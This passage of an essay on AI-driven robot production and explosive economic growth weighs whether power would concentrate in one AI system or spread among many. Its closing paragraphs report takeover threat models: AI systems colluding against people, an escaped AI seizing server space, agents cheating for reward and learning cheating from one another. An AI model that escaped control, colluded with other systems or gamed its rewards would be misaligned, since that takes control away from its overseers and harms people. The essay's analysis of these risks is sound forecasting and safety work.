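How soon robots could match the human workforce depends heavily on the doubling time. Going from 50,000 robots to a billion requires

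log2(1,000,000,000 / 50,000) ≈ 14.3 doublings,

or a little over 14 years at Binder's rate. Davidson and MacAskill also discuss the case for weekly doubling, which would shorten this to about 14 weeks. They discuss limits from natural resources too. A week is very short for a process that includes mining ore and making gearboxes, and it would probably require manufacturing methods that don't exist yet.

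A small remaining need for human labor would also stop the explosion early. Suppose robots do 95 percent of the work in every factory and people have to do the other 5 percent. With the same number of workers, output could grow only 20-fold before everyone was busy, which would take a little over four years at one doubling a year. The boom would therefore end unless robots could do all the work.

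Denain and Rivière leave robots building robots out of their forecasts because they expect this to matter only after many capable robots are at work. If they are right, the current growth in humanoid production is little help in predicting when an industrial explosion might start. A better sign would be a factory that made most of its own replacement parts and needed fewer people every year.

### One system or many

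In 2008 Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson debated whether such growth would happen in one place. Yudkowsky thought a single AI project might improve itself so quickly that it outgrew the rest of the world. Hanson expected progress to come from many small innovations that spread through trade and imitation, so that the whole economy would speed up together.

Hanson's view doesn't require slow growth. In *The Labor-From-Factories Explosion*, on Overcoming Bias, he summarizes human history as three periods of exponential growth, with doubling times of about 250,000 years for foragers, 1,000 years for farmers, and 15 years for industry. The first change made growth 250 times as fast, and the second about 67 times. Another change of similar size would cut the doubling time to between three weeks and three months. Two changes are far too few to establish a law, but the pattern shows that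 someone can expect explosive growth without expecting one winner.

Whether greater capability brings power over the world depends largely on how quickly others can copy the leader's methods. A country with 20 percent of world output that learned to double its economy every year, while the rest of the world still took 15 years, would overtake everyone else combined in just over two years. If the others learned the same methods after one year, the leader's share would rise to about 32 percent and stay there.

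So far the methods seem to spread fairly quickly among companies. Narayanan and Kapoor observe that rivals can match the leading AI models within months. HumanoidMegaHub reports that Agibot, the market leader in humanoid robots, saw its share of shipments fall from 43 percent in the first half of 2026 to 28.8 percent in the third quarter. But the Chinese industry official quoted by Liao said China had shipped 97 percent of the world's humanoids in the first half. Power could spread across companies and still be concentrated in one country. Davidson and MacAskill discuss whether authoritarian states might lose the race to build human-level AI but win the industrial race.

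Spreading AI across many owners would make it harder for one faulty system to take over, since the others could help people stop it. Karnofsky doubts that this balance of power would last. He argues that if the systems all had goals that conflicted with ours and were willing to cooperate, the outcome would depend on their combined strength against ours, whoever officially owned them. He also thinks a world with very few AI systems could be more dangerous in many ways, because one that escaped would face little competition for server space.

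His argument depends on the machines siding with one another. Systems with different goals have no obvious reason to do that, and Redwood Research expects a model that seeks high scores to report another copy's cheating if doing so earns a reward. But Vaid's agents learned to cheat from one another without planning to cooperate. Copies of one model would also share its flaws, so a market with three developers and a billion copies might offer less protection than it seems to.

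Even if AI systems competed with one another, people might still be displaced. Farmers displaced foragers almost everywhere, although no single farm conquered the world, and competition among the farmers did little to help the foragers. People would be in a stronger position if the competing systems still depended on them for part of the work, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that competition would keep rewarding companies that removed that dependence.
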